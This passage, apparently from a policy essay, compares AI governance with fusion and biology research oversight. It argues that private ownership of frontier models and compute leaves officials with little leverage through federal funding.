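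AI differs most from these two fields in who owns the work. Four commissioners could vote on opening American fusion research because the government ran the programme and paid for it. The most capable AI models, the computers that train them and most of the people who understand them belong to private companies. The biology policy depends on the government's role as a funder, and according to a footnote in it, Congress would have to act before officials could stop dangerous research by everyone in the United States. AI companies depend much less on federal grants than university biologists do, so threatening to withdraw research funding would give officials little control over them.
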